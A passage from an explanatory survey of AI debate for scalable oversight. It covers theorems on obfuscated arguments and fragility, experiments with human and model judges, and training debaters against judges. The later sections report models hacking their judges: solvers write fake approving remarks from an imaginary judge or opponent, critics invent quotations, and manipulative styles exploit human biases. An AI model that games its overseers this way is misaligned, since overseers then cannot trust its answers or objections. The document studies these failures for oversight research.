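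Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, since false claims do badly with or without it. They suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, because one bad step invalidates a proof, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in the definition of stability that undermined the main theorem in an earlier version of the paper.

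### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the forum post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol. She admired the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the difficulty had always been telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated is an easy way to keep out false claims, but it also keeps out true ones. She did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. She also considered stability a strong requirement, because it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate.

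Jacob Pfau asked why this was not a substantial advance. He suggested that Barnes may already have known that the obstacle was getting true claims accepted, but that most people who had heard of obfuscated arguments did not, and that the result should change their minds. Irving agreed with Barnes's comment and said he wanted data sets designed to reveal obfuscation and more experiments with people. By its own account, the post does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

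So Pfau and Barnes hardly disagree about what the theorem establishes. Pfau is right that it improves on a game in which a liar could win with an argument nobody could refute. But Barnes's objection stands, because a judge who never believed anything would be completely protected from false claims, and a judge also needs to be able to accept true ones.

Brown-Cohen and Irving show that one way to make an argument stable is to have enough independent evidence for each basic claim the judge would decide. The judge must be able to tell whether the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether people can. Three studies that rely on the same faulty data count for little more than one, as do three similar critics.

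Barnes would like a protocol that shows whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there had been one. Mathematicians can quickly see whether a proposed step in the proof of a primality test is right, so their failure to find a mistake is evidence that the proof is correct, but they can't treat their failure to find a factor of a 617-digit number as evidence that it has none.

Other readers' questions revealed two more assumptions. One reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that Bob has to know what Alice knows, which should hold if they are similar models and Bob can see her reasoning or the information she uses. Another asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as always finding cheerful claims probable. Irving described debate as a fast way to evaluate an enormous tree of human judgements. If bias would make the whole tree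 give the wrong answer, a debate that accurately reproduces that answer will be wrong too.

### Penalising fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob then works out how easily a few wrong answers could overturn her conclusion. If the argument is more fragile than an agreed limit allows, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he has calculated, and the debate moves on to that one. At the end, the judge checks a single subclaim.

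Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so she has lied about at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which papers she lied about, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, slightly more than 1/4, of choosing a lie.

If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single lie is enough to turn a minority into a majority. Checking one of those 50 papers at random would catch the lie with probability 1/50, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of catching it. Under this protocol, Alice loses if Bob instead points out that her argument is too fragile.

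The measure of fragility is *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ, which is equivalent to the stability parameter in prover-estimator debate. Bob gives each of Alice's answers a weight, tᵢ, which can't be negative. Any set of answers whose reversal would overturn her conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q), subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every overturning set

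If 66 of 99 papers support the conclusion, 17 of them would have to be reversed to overturn the majority. Bob can therefore give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 support it, a single reversal overturns the majority, so each supporting paper needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

Bob picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her wrong answers would overturn it, so those answers have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. When the debate continues from there, Alice is again defending something false, and the same reasoning applies. If there are d levels, the chance of catching her in a single debate is at least

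1/ρᵈ

With a ρ of 4 and three levels, one debate has a 1/64 chance of exposing a false claim. Most false claims might survive one debate, but the chance of surviving 191 independent debates is (63/64)¹⁹¹, or just under 5%. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean deciding 99³ of them, or about 970,000. With a ρ of 50, reaching the same confidence would take about 374,000 debates, so the protocol rejects such arguments.

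An honest Alice who has a robust argument and can answer every subclaim wins every time, so in theory one loss is enough to show she lied. This assumes the judge never errs. If the judge wrongly decided 1% of the final subclaims, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 191 debates. The judge would then have to compare how often Alice loses with how often an honest debater would, which would take more debates. Li and colleagues defend the ban on fragile arguments on the grounds that human judgement is imprecise, but their theorem treats each judgement as a fixed yes or no.

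The guarantee is nonetheless stronger than that of prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question separately, not just on average over many questions. Following the rules honestly is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training easier and more stable. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

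### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that the number of human judgements a checker needs grows at least in proportion to ρᵈ. This holds even if Bob and the judge work together, have the whole tree of subclaims, and can ask Alice anything they like.

Suppose Alice's claim is true and the checkers look at only a few of the subclaims at the bottom of the tree. Then there is some set of subclaims that they are unlikely to check but that would make the claim false if reversed. In a world where those subclaims are false and everything else is the same, the checkers will see exactly what they saw before and accept a false claim, unless they happen to check one of the reversed subclaims. With a ρ of 4 at every split and three levels, being right at least 95% of the time in both worlds takes at least 58 judgements. The 191 debates above use one judgement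 each, so the protocol needs at most about 3.3 times the minimum.

The bound assumes that the only way to learn what the judge would say about a subclaim is to ask. All earlier theory about debate treats human judgement as this kind of *black box*. When the judge is a known algorithm, the checker can exploit how it works and use far more powerful methods. Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement like this, but they hope that some weaker departure from the black box might help. Another possibility is for Bob to exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

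### How little the judge has to read

The judge can do very little work herself if Bob finds the errors for her. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues count how many *bits* (single zeros or ones) a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. They put the number at around 20 for an input of a million bits.

The method is a form of cross-examination. Imagine the calculation that settles the question as a network of simple gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If she has cheated, Bob writes down the address of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address, then the gate's two inputs and its output. For a calculation with s gates, she reads at most

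log₂(s) + 3

bits. That is 23 for a million gates and 43 for a million million. She could not do much better. Someone who reads ℓ bits, choosing each in the light of those before it, can reach at most 2^ℓ different places. If the answer depends on every one of a million bits, she must be able to reach all of them, so ℓ has to be at least 20.

This is consistent with the bound of Li and colleagues, who count the human judgements that Bob needs as well as the judge's. *Debate is efficient with your time* counts only what the judge reads and gives the debaters unlimited computing power. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, since real debaters may be unable to find the error. Reading a single bit is also much easier than deciding whether a medical study has a serious flaw.

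### Correct verdicts from slanted debates

Even if a debate always ended with the right verdict, the judge might draw other conclusions from it too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, from September 2026, gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly proves that it is, but of the many ways to prove it, she chooses evidence that hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge wasn't asked to decide who was to blame, so Bob had no reason to discuss it.

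The paper proves that doubly-efficient debate leaves room for this. In the version for varying judgements, Alice reports a probability at each step, and Bob can successfully challenge her only if she is wrong by more than a small tolerance. She can therefore raise every report very slightly if some hidden fact is true and lower it if it is false. No single report is far enough out to lose her the debate. Over many steps, though, the pattern reveals the hidden fact. If the shift is Δ and there are T steps, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to

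Δ² × T

until there is nothing left to reveal. With the constants of the 2023 paper and a K of 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400, so the pattern may become clear only after some millions of steps. A debater who argues in ordinary language has much cruder means available, such as choosing which true things to mention, but the theorem doesn't cover those. It also measures only what someone could infer from the transcript, not whether a judge would notice it or change her mind.

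As a partial remedy, the paper lets Bob challenge Alice's average error over her most recent reports. Random errors tend to cancel out in the average but a consistent slant remains, so checking W reports together can expose a slant about √W times smaller than checking one report can. An honest Alice still wins at least 3/5 of the time on a true claim, and an Alice whose slant is large enough to detect wins at most 1 time in 150. The check requires more work from the judge and is effective only against shifts that stay in the same direction.

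A model's proof that its program works would not help the manager of the village hall if the drama club were at fault in every test booking. The program would list every clash correctly, but she might still conclude that the drama club is careless about checking the calendar.

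## What experiments show about judges who hear objections and answers

In the theorems about debate, the judge only has to decide one last, small question correctly. To measure how well real judges do, researchers give people or weaker models questions with known answers, have them read a debate, and count how often they choose the right side.

### Debates about hidden texts

Debate first did well in reading comprehension experiments where the debaters could see a long story and the judge could not. Very short debates didn't help, but Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges were right more often after a debate than after consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) found the same when weaker models judged stronger ones. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were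 stronger.

In such a debate, an honest debater can often win by quoting the sentence that settles the question. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can read the story too, which suggests that some of the advantage came from finding evidence rather than testing arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tried mathematics, coding and logic tasks where they hid nothing from the judge. On those tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat asking the judge to answer alone. The manager of the village hall is in much the same position as those judges, since nobody hides the program from her but she can't read it.

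### What a debate has to beat

Whether debate seems to work depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a judge who knows nothing about the subject gets 70% right after hearing two copies of the model argue opposite sides. Debate seems to help a lot compared with guessing, which would score 50%. It seems to help just as much compared with a consultancy in which the experimenters make the model defend the wrong answer half of the time, because a judge who believes everything the model says also scores 50%. But in *open consultancy*, where the model defends the answer it would give anyway, the same credulous judge scores 80%, so debate seems to make the judge less accurate.

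The debate may still be worth having. A judge who accepts every answer accepts false ones as readily as true ones, so her verdicts add nothing to what she already knew from the model's record. If she judges a debate instead and is right 70% of the time, whichever side is correct, a verdict for the model's own answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. That verdict raises the probability that the answer is correct from 80% to about 90%, while a verdict against the answer lowers it to about 63%. The model's answer remains her best guess either way, so her accuracy can't rise above 80%. But if she relies only on answers that are at least 85% likely to be correct, she can use the verdict to decide which ones to rely on. This assumes that she judges equally well on the questions the model gets wrong, which may be optimistic, since those are probably the hard ones.

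In practice, it is hard for judges to do better than simply trusting a good model. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 192 people difficult questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and a model that people could talk to was right 75% of the time on its own. People who talked to it freely were right only 69% of the time. Another group first read the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73%, about as well as the model. An extended version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) adds that reading both arguments helped on questions the model got wrong. Overseers most need help on those questions, but reading both arguments gave no overall advantage.

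Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed conversations from experiments by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a model's help had outscored both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That would explain the good scores even if nobody caught an error by questioning the model, but the strategy would stop working once the model knew everything the people knew. People may also have sent more messages about harder questions, so the figures don't show that questioning the model did harm.

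### Five pairs of debater and judge

Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their baseline and hid nothing from the judges. They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. Three pairings worked on 976 programming problems, and the other two on 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another and must apply the same rule to a new grid. A proposer answered, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct.

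They scored the judges with a measure called *macro-F1*. For each of the two possible verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", one calculates

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge can call a program correct or faulty. For each verdict, precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of programs deserving that verdict that receive it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. If 70% of programs are correct, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only about 0.41, because she never catches a faulty program and so scores zero on that verdict.

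In the table, each arrow runs from consultancy to debate. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some checking itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge's error rate | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 19.5% → 12.1% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 19.2% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
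| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 30.3% → 19.3% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 18.1% → 16.9% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 23.6% → 22.4% | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped three of the judges, mostly by getting them to reject wrong answers. The judge in the larger Qwen pair accepted about 95% of correct programs under both protocols, but debate cut the share of faulty programs it accepted from about 61% to about 33%. This raised the likelihood ratio of an acceptance from about 1.6 to about 2.9. For the gpt-oss pair, the ratio stayed between 2.2 and 2.3. The two small changes at the bottom of the table may be due to chance, and the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of about three points.

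Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic offers the judge a "usable advantage". The critic must be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the criticism instead of accepting it on the critic's word. All five debaters were better at checking answers than producing them, including the two that didn't help, so that difference doesn't explain why debate works.

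In one of the programming problems, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total for the sizes of all its branches. With three nodes the total can't be less than 5, but the program accepted a total of 3. When the judge saw only the program, it checked the examples in the problem and one trivial case, then approved the program. After the critic explained what the minimum was, the judge tried three nodes with a total of 3 and found the fault.

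In the other problem, the program printed 4 for an input of zero when the right answer was 1. The critic raised a sound objection by pointing to that input, although it misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge answered the objection on the proposer's behalf with a table that included a made-up special rule for zero, and it stated a confidence of 0.99.

Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and both failed in the other two, so it is hard to say from only five pairings which one matters. Claude Opus alone labelled whether judges had checked anything, and no person verified a sample of its labels. A further experiment supports the condition about the critic's advantage. When the larger Qwen model replaced the smaller one as judge, macro-F1 from seeing the answer alone rose from 0.66 to 0.80, and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

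The judge's instructions also affected the results. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example themselves. Some responded by inventing bugs. One rejected a correct program because of an error that the previous line prevented, even though the proposer and critic both said the program was fine. With a simpler prompt, the smaller Qwen judge did much better under consultancy and about the same under debate, so the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. However, the simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse.

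Even the known answers can be wrong. In earlier experiments on a popular set of programming tasks, the team found that judges accepted far more supposedly wrong programs after debate, largely because of faults in the tests. One task called for a series of dates that included the first and last days, but its test counted the days between them, so it required nine dates for 1 to 10 January. The judge accepted programs that gave ten, and this was scored as a mistake. A review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

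A more basic objection is that these were hardly debates, since the critic may agree with the proposer, and both do well if the answer is correct and the critic says so. This leaves out the case that most worries people who work on oversight, in which a capable model tries to convince the judge of something false. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format is collaborative. They chose it because letting the critic agree makes for a fair comparison with a consultant that can choose its answer. They also plan to train models both in this format and in one where a debater wins only if its opponent loses. Their results therefore measure what a judge gains from an honest second opinion, and a judge might gain less when models are trying to deceive it.

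### Taking the rebuttals away

Elasky and colleagues also ran a version of the debates in which the judge saw only the proposed answer and the critic's opening criticism, not the replies that followed. Removing these later speeches made no measurable difference for the three pairs that debate had helped. The judges gave the same verdict as in the full debates in 94% to 99% of cases. The shorter version cost about a third as much for the larger Qwen pair.

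This result counts against the hope that answers to objections will show which claims to believe, but the experiment left little room for them to help. A defence can help only if the judge would otherwise reject something correct. In the larger Qwen pair, judges who saw only the criticism wrongly rejected 3.4% of the answers they judged, and in the two logic pairs they wrongly rejected less than 1%. Even a perfect defence could not have raised accuracy by more than those amounts. If the critics had objected more often or less fairly, the proposer would have had many more wrong rejections to correct.

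The rules also did not let either side change its position, so a proposer who realised that the critic was right could not give the most useful kind of answer, which was to concede or repair the program. In the village hall, a repaired program would help the manager far more than further argument about the old one.

These judges could also work through the code or the grid themselves. A judge who can't may need the proposer's reply to tell whether an objection matters. But critics don't always take a good reply into account. In one case, a critic left out a step that lowers a counter and so claimed that a correct program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the mistake.

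The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, changed 104 rejections to acceptances and only 28 acceptances to rejections when it read the replies. It accepted 88% of correct programs, up from 83%, but also 43% of faulty ones, up from 32%. Its error rate barely changed, but the likelihood ratio of an acceptance fell from about 2.6 to about 2.1, so a claim it accepted after reading an objection and a reply was less likely to be true than one it accepted after reading the objection alone.

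None of this settles whether rebuttals are useful for training models, since the experiment measured only verdicts.

### People who begin with a false belief

In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the researchers picked ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. They arranged for about half of the human judges in each group to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each judge chose between two more specific statements, such as whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or had only supported exploratory research. The judge then read a debate about the statements and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The human experiments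 produced 507 judgements.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance, although judges became more confident. The consultant had to defend the false statement in half of the sessions, which made consultancy the easier kind of baseline for debate to beat.

The size of debate's effect is less certain than the headline figures suggest. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so its score would have risen towards 50% even if people had reconsidered their answers at random. Three other groups that read debates started between 50% and 52% and gained between about 4 and 11 points, but none of these gains was statistically significant on its own. One of these groups answered a different question about the same subject after the debate, and Carro and colleagues take its score of 58.4% as a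 sign that the correction carried over, though with so few people it may also be luck. All four groups improved, which is encouraging, but a gain of ten points seems a safer guess than sixteen.

People's judgements after a debate were more accurate when they were confident. About 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which were just over a quarter of the total. Someone who requires at least 70% accuracy could therefore rely on the confident judgements and seek other evidence for the rest. Combining several people's judgements, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

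Results for model judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The better models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so they could learn little from a debate. Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold the false belief. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. But the prompt included instructions both to answer from an assigned point of view and to abandon it for good enough reasons. A model that stuck to its view may have been following instructions, so we can learn little from this about how it would treat a mistake of its own.

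In panels of identical models, judges in the minority also abandoned a correct answer more often than they adopted one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discussed it, a copy that was alone in holding the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that was alone in holding the wrong answer switched to the correct one 17.7% of the time. With seven copies, the figures were 16.5% for correct judges in the minority and 8.6% for wrong ones. This happened even though the correct judges had reported more confidence. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

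The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and gave them different personas. In panels of seven, 11.1% of judges in a correct minority gave way, compared with 27.8% of those in an incorrect one. The difference between mixed and unmixed panels was clear with seven judges, but could be chance with three. Unmixed panels have the same problem as critics who miss the same things, but their judges also talk each other out of correct answers. It isn't known whether varying the models or the personas made the difference, because the mixed panels did both.

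### How easily judges are swayed

Judges can also respond to how a debater argues, whatever the merits of the case. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 68 debates based on four detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story.

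In 64 of the debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a weakness in human judgement. That side might repeat an early fact so that readers anchored on it, argue at greater length, or use logical fallacies or technical jargon. Overall, these styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The effects of the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant by itself.

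The average may overstate how well such tricks usually work, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges. But they also told the debaters which trick to use, and a model that had practised on thousands of judges might find better ones. The effects might cancel out if both sides used the same tricks, but the study didn't test this because only one side was manipulated at a time.

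Only 30% of the judges could say which side had been using a trick. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other kinds of reasons, such as motive. This fits the idea that an answer is most useful when it directs the judge to something she can check, though careful readers may simply be more likely to cite evidence.

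Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The average was 52%, barely better than a coin toss. The gap may not reflect an advantage to speaking first, because each story kept the same speaking order throughout. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two of the four stories, and those two may have been easier to solve.

An earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite advantage. Its model judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, strongly favoured whichever side spoke second in each round. Experimenters can address either advantage by having debaters write their turns at the same time, and by showing each debate in both orders, as the 2026 study of human judges did.

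The 2025 study mainly tested whether models argue worse for things they don't believe. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. The researchers had first asked each model for its own view several times, in different words, and dropped any question on which a model was inconsistent. All four were more persuasive when they defended the view they had given. But another model that compared single arguments rated those against a debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

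Carro and colleagues take the debaters' advantage as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. The judge chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing. The study also can't show whether the better-liked arguments were the true ones, because its questions had no agreed answers. When the researchers described a judge who would disagree with a model's view, the model often chose to defend the judge's view instead.

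People who have time to check a model's confident answers may still trust the wrong ones. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers for several weeks and gave each of them 48 questions with long answers from GPT-4. All of them could research the answers online, and half also received questions from the model to guide their research. The guidance gave no overall advantage. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when they were wrong.

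### Letting the models agree

Debaters have to keep arguing even if one has convinced the other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Two models that have given different answers look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which they disagree. After each exchange, either model may adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then reads the discussion and decides.

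The team tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models had been right. Averaged over the two pairs of models and two weak judges, the results were:

| What the judge had to go on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| A collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

Here too, whether collaboration seems to work depends on the baseline. It scored much higher than debate, but debate did slightly worse than a coin toss between the two answers, which would have scored 50% because one of them was always right. A judge who ignored the discussion and always believed the better model of the pair would have scored 64.6%.

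The results also differed greatly between the two pairs. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, collaboration scored 56.5%, compared with 59.3% for letting the models argue separately and 64.4% for trusting Claude. With the open models GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, collaboration scored 67.6%, a little better than trusting Kimi (64.9%). Jiang and colleagues also tried stronger judges for the first pair, and those judges did slightly better with debate than with collaboration.

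The judge has almost no influence on the outcome of the collaborative protocol. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge adopted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. The accuracy of its verdicts therefore depended largely on whether the models had agreed on the right answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, but a judge this compliant would not stop two dishonest models from getting a false answer accepted.

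Even with honest models, agreement is evidence that an answer is right only if a model gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones. GPT-4o switched to its partner's wrong answer 86% of the time when its own was correct, and switched 87% of the time when its own was wrong, so its concessions were almost no evidence of who was right. Kimi K2 gave up correct answers 27% of the time and wrong ones 48% of the time, so its concessions were some evidence.

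## What training models to win debates does to their answers

Most of the models in those experiments were not trained to win debates. When developers reward a model for convincing a judge, it may learn judge hacking more easily than it learns to be right, and the judge's approval can then lose most of its value as evidence.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this loss in small language models trained to solve arithmetic word problems. Another model judged each solution without seeing the right answer, and the reward depended on how likely it rated the solution to be correct. In one pairing, the judge initially accepted 80% of correct solutions and 26.5% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3. After the solving model had trained for 100 steps, the judge accepted 86% of wrong solutions, so the ratio was at most 1.16 even if it accepted every correct one.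 The solving model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%.

A wrong solution could get past a judge with a simple error. In one that a stronger judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A critic could have caught this by adding the numbers again. Debate training provides a critic and trains it along with the model it criticises, so that it can keep up.

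### Adding a critic to the training

A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success. Both projects assigned debaters the wrong answer half the time, so they could not show whether training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

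Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The model started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The team used the correct answers only to measure progress.

They compared three protocols:

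- *Solution only*: the judge reads the model's solution and decides whether the final answer is correct.
- *With critique*: the judge also reads a critic's attack on the solution.
- *With critique and rebuttal*: the solver replies to the critic before the judge decides.

The same model played solver and critic, with different instructions for each role. In a separate run, the team rewarded the solver for matching the true answers, to see how much improvement was possible.

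They measured the judge's quality with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC. Let TP and FN be the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and let FP and TN be the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and one that does no better than chance has an MCC of 0. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85% and its MCC is 0.58. If the solver then learns to win approval for almost anything, the judge might accept 74 of the correct solutions and 22 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy would drop only to 77%, but its MCC would drop to 0.24.

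Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

Two points is a small gain, but keeping it is valuable because developers who have no correct answers to compare with can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

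The comparison combined three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they say this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. For debate, they also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning alone might have delayed the hacking, though it would not obviously explain the higher peak.

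Without a critic, the solver developed crude tricks, such as writing remarks as if they came from the judge or from an opponent who approved of the solution. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. One problem asked in how many orders a secretary might type the letters left after lunch, if new letters go on top of the pile and letter 8 has already been typed. The solver assumed that letter 9 would come first and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch or might receive it later in the afternoon. The solution included an imaginary opponent who could find no flaw, and it predicted an "Easy win". The judge made the same mistake and approved the solution.

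Learning to please the judge carried over to new problems better than learning mathematics did. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a trick that pleases the judge is useful on every problem, whereas a mathematical technique is useful on only some.

Some solvers were also instructed to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. Early in training, one of them revealed this instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later these solvers stopped following the instruction, and their accuracy peaked at about the usual level. Training without a critic had a similar effect. An instruction is also probably much easier to train away than a goal the model has learned.

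### What the critics learned

Early in training, the critics often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did. The team told some critics to act as honest brokers and confirm correct solutions, and others to make the strongest case against every solution, but the reward produced the same behaviour in both. The critics learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, which helped the judge. They also learned to nitpick the wording of problems, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex.

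When the judge was weaker, the models mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis.

Critics also benefited from writing at length. In early runs without a word limit, their critiques grew much longer and they won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake. The team thinks that critics will hack the judge by default unless the rules restrain them.

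They are willing to accept some dishonesty from critics because they plan to keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. This is reasonable if the goal is a better solver, but a model can give better answers while becoming a worse source of objections. The manager of the village hall might get a better program from a model trained this way, but she couldn't assume that its criticism of another program was honest.

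Another experiment trained only the critic, using the true answers to reward it. The critic learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. The hope that lies are easier to refute than to tell depends on the judge accepting sound refutations, so it may not be enough for the critic to find the error.

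Rebuttals helped only when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge's MCC then held up best with a critique and rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither, and the solver's accuracy followed the same order. A solver trained with the weakened judge, a critique, and a rebuttal became almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a critique. Rebuttals gave no benefit with the normal judge in preliminary runs, because the critique had already kept that judge reliable.

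This is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals added nothing when critics seldom made unfair objections. But the solvers' replies were not always good answers. In one exchange, the solver had correctly solved a problem about powers, and the critic merely asked the judge to look carefully at a derivative. The solver restated the derivative, called it "standard and correct" and dismissed the critique as baseless. The judge reached the right verdict, but a confident solver could have written a similar reply about a wrong derivative.

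### Whether the critic has to be trained

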